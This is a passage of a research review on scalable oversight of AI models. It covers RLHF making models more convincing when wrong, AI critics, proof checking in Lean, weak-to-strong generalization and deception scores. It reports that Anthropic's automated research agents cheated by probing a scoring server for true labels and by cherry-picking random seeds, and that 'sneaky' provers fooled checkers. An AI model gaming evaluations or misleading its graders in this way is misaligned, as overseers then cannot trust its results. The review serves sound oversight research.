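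Post-training is more worrying. The GPT-4o update raised persuasiveness by about 40% in one step, with no apparent change in the model's size. Failures would have had to fall by almost 30% to make up for that, but the newer version made more false claims. Researchers had told it to argue a political case, so the result may not carry over to ordinary work.

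## Experiments on people who grade AI answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing when it is wrong, even if no one tells it to persuade. Human overseers graded the model's answers, and the researchers used an answer key to identify grading mistakes.

### Graders before and after RLHF

The researchers used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. A Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and a DeepSeek model wrote programs. The researchers first trained each model to imitate good examples, then trained a copy of it further with RLHF. People graded outputs from both versions without knowing which version each came from.

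For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained for the task on people's judgments of similar arguments and one general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

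Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage as they did so. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups had passed a trial round that removed careless graders, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions.

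| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. A developer who tracked only approval would have thought the models were improving. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

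Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the RLHF version, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Laziness can't explain it either, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF version's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The evaluators' comments give some idea of what changed. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more plausible. The RLHF version of the programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so graders gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. The original model's programs often failed the grader's first test. In one case,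 the RLHF version's program passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, against 58.3% for the original's program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which models received only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the questions, part of this benefit arose because the true reward did not depend on the quality of the argument. The arguments were unconvincing, so graders often chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as not approving. In programming, graders became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

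The researchers varied the training but not the model size or the evaluators' ability. The results show that one kind of training made two small models harder to grade, but they can't show whether a larger model would have been harder still.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment but ended up challenging it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the reward models for the question task received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but had no passage to test it against.

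The model in training had hardly more information, because the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and then had to invent an argument for it.

They repaired the setup for the general reward by showing both models the whole passage, replacing Llama 2 with a newer Llama model that could fit it, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they hid part of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model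 or prompt as well as on the missing text.

Wen and colleagues told the challengers that the flaws were part of the design, since real graders also work with limited information. That is a fair reason to give the reward model too little information, but a weaker reason to hide the passage from the answering model, which a developer would normally try to avoid doing.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their criticism does not undermine its finding that people who could see the passage accepted more wrong answers. It does cast doubt on how often ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the reward there could detect at least some wrong programs. However, the experiment's code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.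 The programming result also rests on only ten graders, and its statistical support is marginal (p = 0.049).

In the original version, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 70.2% after. Roughly half of all answers were wrong, so undetected failures rose from about 22% of outputs to about 35%. The repaired model would be wrong only 28% of the time, so evaluators would have to accept about 80% of its wrong answers before undetected failures exceeded the 22% seen before training.

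This suggests a different reading of the experiment from the usual one. The model learned to write convincing answers when it usually had no way to find correct ones. This gave it a strong incentive to mislead, and giving it the means to answer correctly removed much of that incentive. Greater capability should also reduce the incentive on tasks that become feasible. The danger should then shift to tasks that are still too hard for the model but on which it can already write a convincing answer.

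### Giving graders an AI critic

In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike said that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks models can attempt, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably judge stays the same. He expected RLHF to start failing once models attempt tasks too hard for people to judge reliably. An AI assistant could postpone that point, because it is much easier to confirm a bug that someone has pointed out than to find it in a large program.

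However, the assistant can miss bugs, so although a confirmed bug proves that a program is faulty, finding none doesn't prove that the program is correct.

Leike had worked on an early test of the idea. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the useful criticism was that the kingdom was in a video game. People found about 50% more flaws when they could see a model's criticisms. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

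The researchers compared five models of different ability, and few other grading studies have varied capability. The stronger models' answers were harder to criticise, but the stronger models were also generally better at criticising their own answers. An answer can be hard to criticise because it has fewer flaws or because its flaws are subtler, and only subtler flaws make supervision harder. In either case, using each new model as a critic gives the overseer a chance to keep up.

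In a less encouraging comparison, Saunders and colleagues measured how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed against how well it could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, so a strong model may recognise a bad answer without being able, or inclined, to tell the grader why.

OpenAI later applied the method to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that people preferred the model's criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and that the model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so they helped mostly by filtering out false alarms.

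Bowman's experiment, in which people with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant and their own unaided scores, used a design called sandwiching. The researchers pick a task on which the model does better than the participants but worse than experts, and use the experts' answers as the key. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task and excluded one from the results because that person beat the model unaided. The person excluded from the exam questions scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others, and the person excluded from the story questions scored 89%, against 49%. On each task, the same model therefore did better than four of the participants and worse than the fifth, although all five came through the same recruiter.

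### When the assistant is the better judge

By 2025 the assistant could be clearly more accurate than the people it was helping. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation at Google DeepMind. Participants, who could search the web, judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times and took the majority verdict. The size of the majority served as its confidence, which was a good guide to how often it was right.

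| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging its 280 least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

People improved the result because they were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and unaided people on 71.3%. With the evidence and a majority vote, people reached 84.5%. The full combination made 29% fewer errors than the AI alone, and people had to check only about one sentence in seven.

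The graders' accuracy depended heavily on what they saw. When Jain and colleagues showed them the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did very well if the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong, and overall they gained nothing. Showing them only the search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. The physicians who abandoned correct diagnoses had seen an AI's verdict with its citations, the kind of display that lowered graders' accuracy here when the AI was wrong.

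The advantage was also temporary. When the researchers retested the same pool of participants, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped significantly, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were unaided. Assistance that helps novices may need to change as they learn.

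It may also have to change as the AI improves. If the fact-checker's accuracy on its least confident cases rose above about 85%, the people in this experiment would no longer improve overall accuracy, even with help. Jain and colleagues still want people involved, partly because a capable model might sabotage the rating process, though their fact-checker had no reason to. The study shows that a mixed team can outperform a stronger AI judge, but it doesn't test the team against a model that has learned the judge's weaknesses, since nobody had trained Gemini to get sentences past the fact-checker.

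### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a grader no longer has to follow the argument. People or models can write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. If even one step in ten million does not follow, the check fails, however persuasive the text is or capable the model that wrote it.

The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a checked version in about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, which expert readers had let through. One was a flawed argument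 for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes how the new proof works around it.

Someone still has to make sure that the computer checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A straightforward two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the faulty statement as well formed, though it would never accept a proof of it.

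A false statement is therefore less dangerous than one that is true and provable but weaker than the one people wanted. To rule out a weaker statement for the classification, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof went through, since leaving a real group off the list would have made the theorem false. But the proof could also go through if a definition were accidentally too broad.

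Even so, a person needs to read only one line of definitions for about every 7,700 lines of proof, which computers check instead. This checking can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and the job needed one with 96 cores.

A reader also has to find out which theorem a Lean file proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries.

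The written argument can also differ from the checked one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. This matters mainly to readers who plan to learn from the written proof or reuse a step from it, since the Lean proof is enough to show that a correctly stated theorem is true.

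Bastounis and colleagues also point out that an AI translating a text into Lean could easily change its meaning to get a version that passes. Wen's programming model had the same incentive, though the weak point there was the tests rather than the translation. The obvious defence is for people to settle the formal statement first and leave only the proof to the model.

Mathematicians differ on how much they gain when a proof passes a formal check. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, because he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Lean is a good authority for supervision. The part of it that guarantees correctness has had at least one bug, but such bugs are rare and people can fix them, whereas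 nobody can make a reader able to follow 43 million lines.

A proof checker moves the turning point but doesn't remove it. The false positive rate comes to depend on how hard the statement is to read rather than how hard the proof is to follow, and statements can be difficult too. In Lean, stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if a model will do all the writing.

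### Partial checks and legible answers

Most work can be checked only partially or not at all. Ordinary software has tests, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. In Wen's programming experiments, a model rewarded for passing two simple tests learned to write faulty programs that also passed people's tests. This happened far less when the reward required passing the full set of tests. Training on a partial check can therefore make supervision harder.

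A summary, a research strategy or an economic policy can't be checked against a formal statement, so graders have to rely entirely on their own understanding. Leike gave the example of economic policy, where he doubted that people have a good way to tell which policies are good even without AI. If supervision does start to get harder as models improve, it should happen first on tasks like these.

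Another option is to train models to write answers that people can check more easily. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to check. To counter this, they trained a small model to judge solutions and rewarded a larger one for correct solutions that the small model accepted. They also rewarded a "sneaky" version of the larger model for wrong solutions that the small model accepted, which forced the small model to become a better judge. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking solutions from the version rewarded for correct ones.

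The legible model solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone. Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often each model is wrong and how often graders accept its errors. Suppose the model trained for correctness is right 95% of the time and graders accept 60% of its errors, so 3% of its outputs are undetected failures. A legible model that is right 92% of the time, with graders accepting 30% of its errors, would lower that to 2.4%. If it were right only 88% of the time, the rate would be 3.6%, higher than without legibility training.

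People also became worse at checking the sneaky solutions as training went on. The method can therefore produce a model that deceives people more convincingly along with one that explains its answers more clearly, and a developer who uses it needs another way to make sure the released model is the one that explains clearly.

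## Training strong models on weak supervision

Graders who make mistakes may still be good enough to train a model. If the model already understands a task, their labels only have to show it which task to do, and it may do the task better than the graders can. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. If this happened reliably, people could train models whose outputs they could no longer judge well, and the claim that supervision later gets harder would matter less for training.

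In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested training a strong model on weak supervision. No model at the time surpassed people in every area, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model being trained.

### Three models and one ratio

The experiment compares three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small model that researchers train on true labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
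2. The strong student is a large model that trains on those flawed labels.
3. The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on true labels instead.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling model despite the supervisor's mistakes. If the student does worse than its supervisor, the PGR is negative.

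A student with a high PGR can still make many more errors than the ceiling model when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is wide. Suppose the supervisor scores 50% and the ceiling model 99%. A PGR of 0.9 puts the student at 94.1%, so it makes almost six times as many errors as the ceiling model. If the supervisor scores 95% instead, the same PGR puts the student at 98.6%, and it makes only 1.4 times as many errors.

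PGR can also fall while the student's accuracy rises. Suppose a larger student has a ceiling of 95% and reaches 77.5% under the same 60% supervisor. Its error rate is 22.5%, down from 28% for the smaller student, but its PGR has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, and the accuracy lost to bad labels has grown from 8 points to 17.5. Supervision has become easier if measured by the student's errors, but harder if measured by how much of the student's ability the supervisor can bring out.

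### OpenAI's results from 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The models chose between two answers in 22 language tasks, found the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicted which of ChatGPT's responses people had preferred, as a reward model does.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | Trend as the student grew under a fixed supervisor |
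|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stayed low |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but how the results changed with capability depended on the task. Results were worst in reward modelling, the closest of the three tasks to how companies train chatbots. The strongest student was GPT-4, which the models of 2026 far surpass, so the trends may not have continued.

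The chess puzzles come closest to the pattern in which supervision gets easier and then harder. With the same supervisor and puzzles, accuracy rose as the student grew, then flattened, and may have declined for the largest students. The researchers also tried bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains a slightly stronger one, which trains a stronger one still, and so on up to the largest. With two intermediate models, accuracy on the puzzles kept rising with student size. The overseer improved in this case, since each model learned from one not much weaker than itself. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

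On the language tasks, the researchers got their largest improvement from a confidence loss, which changes the training target so that the student can keep confident answers the supervisor disagrees with. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%. The confidence loss rounds the student's 90% up to 100% and, in a typical version, averages it with the supervisor's 30%, so the target becomes 65% and the student keeps its answer. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For small students it was slightly worse than ordinary training, presumably because their confident answers were less often right.

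### Replications with open models

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model under two supervisors, GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the PGR for science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA).

| Task | GPT-2, ordinary training | GPT-2, confidence loss | Qwen 1.8B, ordinary training | Qwen 1.8B, confidence loss |
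|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On SciQ, ordinary training gave almost the same PGR under both supervisors, but the student got 22.1% of questions wrong under GPT-2 and 11.9% under the better supervisor. A developer who compared only the PGRs would have missed that the student made nearly twice as many errors under GPT-2.

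On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its GPT-2 supervisor, although it helped when the supervisor was better. Burns and colleagues had found the loss most useful when the gap between student and supervisor was wide. The loss reinforces the student's own predictions, including its mistakes, so whether it helps depends on how well the student can already do the task. A developer without true labels may not be able to tell.

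Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the strong model could answer a question correctly. They then used the model's own labels where it probably could and adjusted versions of the supervisor's labels elsewhere. With GPT-2 supervising, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose to 0.65 on SciQ, 0.15 on BoolQ and 0.35 on CosmosQA. Training the classifier required true labels from other tasks.

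The effects of weak supervision can also differ between measures within a single experiment. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the sizes of the teacher and student in distillation during pretraining, where the student learns from the teacher's predicted probabilities. Smaller teachers improved larger students on downstream tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of text. But every smaller teacher made the largest student, which had 8 billion parameters, worse on text like the training data.

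### How a student can surpass its supervisor

It is not obvious why a model trained to reproduce flawed labels would be more accurate than those labels. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms, and each works only under certain conditions.

One is complementary knowledge. The supervisor has trained on true labels for the task and knows some things that the student doesn't, while the student knows others from its pretraining. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The strong models began at 75.1% accuracy on average, below their supervisors' 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, they reached 82.5%.

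The researchers then compared each student with a ceiling model trained on true labels. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it had drawn on its own knowledge. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned things from the supervisor that training on true labels had not brought out. The ceiling models averaged 86.3% accuracy, but this is not a true upper limit, because a student that combined both models' knowledge would have reached 89.2%.

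This mechanism fails when the student and supervisor make the same mistakes. Students gained less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the models, so similarity explains only part of the variation in gains.

Regularization is another mechanism that can let a student outperform its teacher, even if the student has no extra knowledge. It penalizes complicated solutions, which discourages a model from fitting noise. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed it in ridge regression, which fits a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients. In their model, the best penalty for the teacher is σ²γ, where σ² is the amount of noise in its labels and γ is the number of input variables divided by the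 number of training examples. With σ² = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the best penalty is 0.2. A teacher with a smaller penalty has fitted some noise, which a student with a suitable penalty can often smooth away. If the teacher's penalty in this example is 0.2 or more, no student can outperform it this way.

A student may therefore surpass a badly trained teacher without being any more capable. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a more general model. It finds that a student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as data grows if the teacher's error comes mostly from chance variation in its training sample, but only under further conditions if that error comes mostly from systematic bias.

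A student whose pretraining suits the task better can outperform even a perfectly tuned teacher. In the third part of Moniri and Hassani's analysis, the student learns an easy, task-specific pattern from the teacher and keeps a harder, more general pattern from pretraining. This fails if the student did not learn the harder pattern in pretraining.

A student can sometimes learn a harder pattern than the one its weak supervisor relies on. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies data in which some examples contain an easy clue, some a hard clue and some both. Suppose a weak model recognises dogs only by their faces. It correctly labels photographs that show both face and tail, so a stronger student can learn from them what a dog's tail looks like. The student can then recognise a dog from behind, where the supervisor could only guess. Without enough photographs showing both,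 the student can't learn to associate the tail with dogs.

Burns and colleagues found some evidence that pretraining supplies much of the relevant knowledge. They trained a simple linear classifier on the strong model's internal activity, using true labels, to test how easily it could identify the right answers. The classifier averaged 72% before the model was trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on true labels. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, even where the model did not give them.

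### When more weak labels make the student worse

Even when a supervisor's labels are useful, adding more of them may not help, because a student trained on enough of them can learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that a student can outperform a teacher of equal capacity when it sees a limited number of the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher is a linear formula with 100 coefficients. A student that sees its answers to 100 different questions can work out every coefficient and becomes an exact copy. A student that sees only two answers learns almost nothing. With some number in between, the student may pick up more of the teacher's knowledge than of its noise, and then it does better than the teacher. The numbers of answers that produce this benefit can also form two separate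 ranges, with the student doing worse than the teacher between them.

When the researchers gave the student more capacity than the teacher, too many labels still destroyed the student's advantage in some conditions. In others, extra labels helped, but only if the student exceeded a certain size. The researchers also cite a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage even across a large capability gap.

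Training for too long can have the same effect. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with plentiful data, the student first corrected the teacher's errors, but further training brought it back to about the teacher's level. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student too much, based on theory and experiments.

These curves rise and fall as the number of labels or the length of training increases, but the models' capability stays constant. They are not evidence that supervision gets easier and then harder as models improve.

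Training every student model for the same time could make supervision appear to get easier and then harder as models become more capable. In OpenAI's reward modelling experiments, students only slightly stronger than their supervisor usually kept improving throughout training, while students far ahead of their supervisor often improved at first and then got worse, before they had seen all the data once. The largest students can therefore look harder to supervise at the end of training than they were at their best. Stopping at the best moment raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required true labels.

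### Mistakes that models share

The value of complementary knowledge makes it important whether models are becoming more alike. To measure this, researchers have to allow for chance, because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they in fact coincide on 91%, they have covered half the distance from 82% to 100%, and their similarity is 0.5. In general,

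similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues refined this measure by using the models' probabilities and counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

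This could undermine supervision of one model by another. Suppose an overseer accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made a mistake on the same question. If both models are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong on 4% of questions, and those errors go undetected. Now suppose a newer pair is right 90% of the time but has a similarity of 0.5, as in the example above. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, so more errors get past the overseer even though each model makes half as many as its predecessor.

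This arithmetic shows how a turning point could arise without any model becoming more persuasive. The numbers are invented, and we don't know whether real similarity is rising fast enough to produce one. An overseer may also spot an error in an answer it could not have produced itself. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025 and from comparisons between models of similar accuracy, so it applies more to models checking their peers than to weak models training strong ones.

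Goel and colleagues found more direct evidence that similarity affects judgment. They had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

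According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, people who combine evidence that an AI system is safe can also reach a wrong overall assessment if they misjudge how much the pieces depend on one another, even if every piece is right.

### Errors where the supervisor is unsure

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a strong student behaves well wherever its supervisor knows the answer and badly elsewhere. They had a weak model train a strong one to prefer harmless answers, then repeated the training with a conflicting goal, either a direct reward for harmful choices or ordinary training to be helpful.

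The deception score is based on the cases that the student got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it. It is the share of these cases in which the strong model knew the right answer and the weak model did not. A model counts as knowing an answer if its confidence in it is at least 75%. If there are 200 such cases, and only the strong model knew the answer in 60 of them, the score is 30%.

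Yang and colleagues found such cases in almost all of their experiments, and the score rose as the gap between the models widened. Training an intermediate model first helped somewhat. This is some of the most direct evidence from weak-to-strong training that supervision gets harder as the capability gap grows, but the score could rise for reasons unrelated to deception.

A wider gap means more questions that only the strong model can answer. If these make up 10% of the test for one student and 30% for a stronger one, randomly scattered errors would give scores of 10% and 30%.

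The training method may also concentrate errors where the supervisor's confidence is low. The student learns from the supervisor's probabilities, so a label of 95% pulls it strongly towards the right answer, while a label of 55% barely does. In the version with a direct reward for harmful choices, the reward applies once the student's confidence in the harmless answer falls below 50%. For a single example taken alone, the published formula then pulls that confidence towards two thirds of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's confidence is 95%, the target is 63% and the student recovers, but if it is 60%, the target is 40% and the student stays wrong. The dividing line is 75%, which the researchers also used as the threshold for judging the supervisor's knowledge.

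This can't explain all the results, because Yang and colleagues report similar patterns with other thresholds and with ordinary helpfulness training. But it shows that a student can go wrong in its supervisor's blind spots without any representation of what the supervisor can see.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure, the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong while the weak model was close to undecided. This measure also has "deception" in its name, but it counts confident mistakes even when there is no conflicting goal. Across four combinations of training methods, the best warning sign was high variance in the strong model's scores.

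Whatever their cause, errors like these are a problem for an overseer who defers to a strong model because it is confident. They also suggest which cases to check. A developer could send experts the cases where a weak supervisor is undecided, much as Jain and colleagues had people check the cases on which their AI fact-checker was least confident.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported much higher PGRs than earlier work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose methods, run experiments and share their findings. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

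Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Many of their methods estimated which labels were reliable. One trained the strong model first on the half of the labels with the highest supervisor confidence, and reached 0.68. Another used the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's own predictions to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong, and reached 0.78.

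The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and some changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the PGR rose, which told them the true label. Others trained with many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. In coding tasks, agents ran the programs to test them, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student's knowledge. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

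Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. The 0.97 may still be inflated, because agents that receive a score after every attempt can fit their methods to a particular test without doing anything that looks like cheating. The researchers acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of development.

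Tests on other tasks are more informative. The best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double what the human-tuned methods had achieved. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. The researchers also applied the method that had earlier scored 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved results by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own opinions well enough. The study shows that automated research can greatly improve weak supervision of a small model on some tasks, but not that the improvement carries over to a large commercial model.

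A follow-up from August 2026, also titled *Automated Alignment Researchers*, had agents work on ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the one they had practised on. This is encouraging, but the increase is small compared with the range of model sizes in OpenAI's 2023 experiments.

### People as the weak supervisors

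The main limit of all these experiments is that the supervisor is a weak model, whose mistakes may not resemble a person's. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which helps explain why PGR rose on the language tasks. But the students' earlier training gave them no reason to learn how a small model goes wrong, while it did include vast amounts of human writing. Future models may be very good at predicting what a person would say, so a model trained on human labels could learn to imitate the graders, including their mistakes, more easily than to give its own best answer. The rise in PGR on the language tasks might then not carry over to human supervisors.

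The students may also have had an advantage because their training text included people discussing and solving similar tasks. Superhuman models would lack this advantage on tasks beyond human ability, since no such text exists for them. To check whether this mattered, Burns and colleagues had the image classifier AlexNet supervise a much stronger vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student still clearly surpassed its supervisor. This is reassuring about image recognition, but people can also recognise objects in photographs, so the experiment did not test a task beyond human ability.

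The student also isn't trying to mislead anyone. In the standard set-up, it chooses between given answers, and the supervisor finishes labelling before the student's training begins, so the student can't persuade the supervisor or hide work from it, unlike a model in real use or in the games that Engels and colleagues studied. Burns and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, where a model learns to exploit flaws in its grader.

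*When Agents Collude* (2026) comes closer to realistic behaviour. A weaker model trained for honesty supervises a stronger student's own actions, word by word, in tasks where deception would benefit the student. The researchers then measure whether the student takes harmful actions, reports them falsely and maintains the false account when questioned. This design tests whether a strong model can learn honesty from a weak one, but not whether a student already determined to deceive could pretend to learn it.

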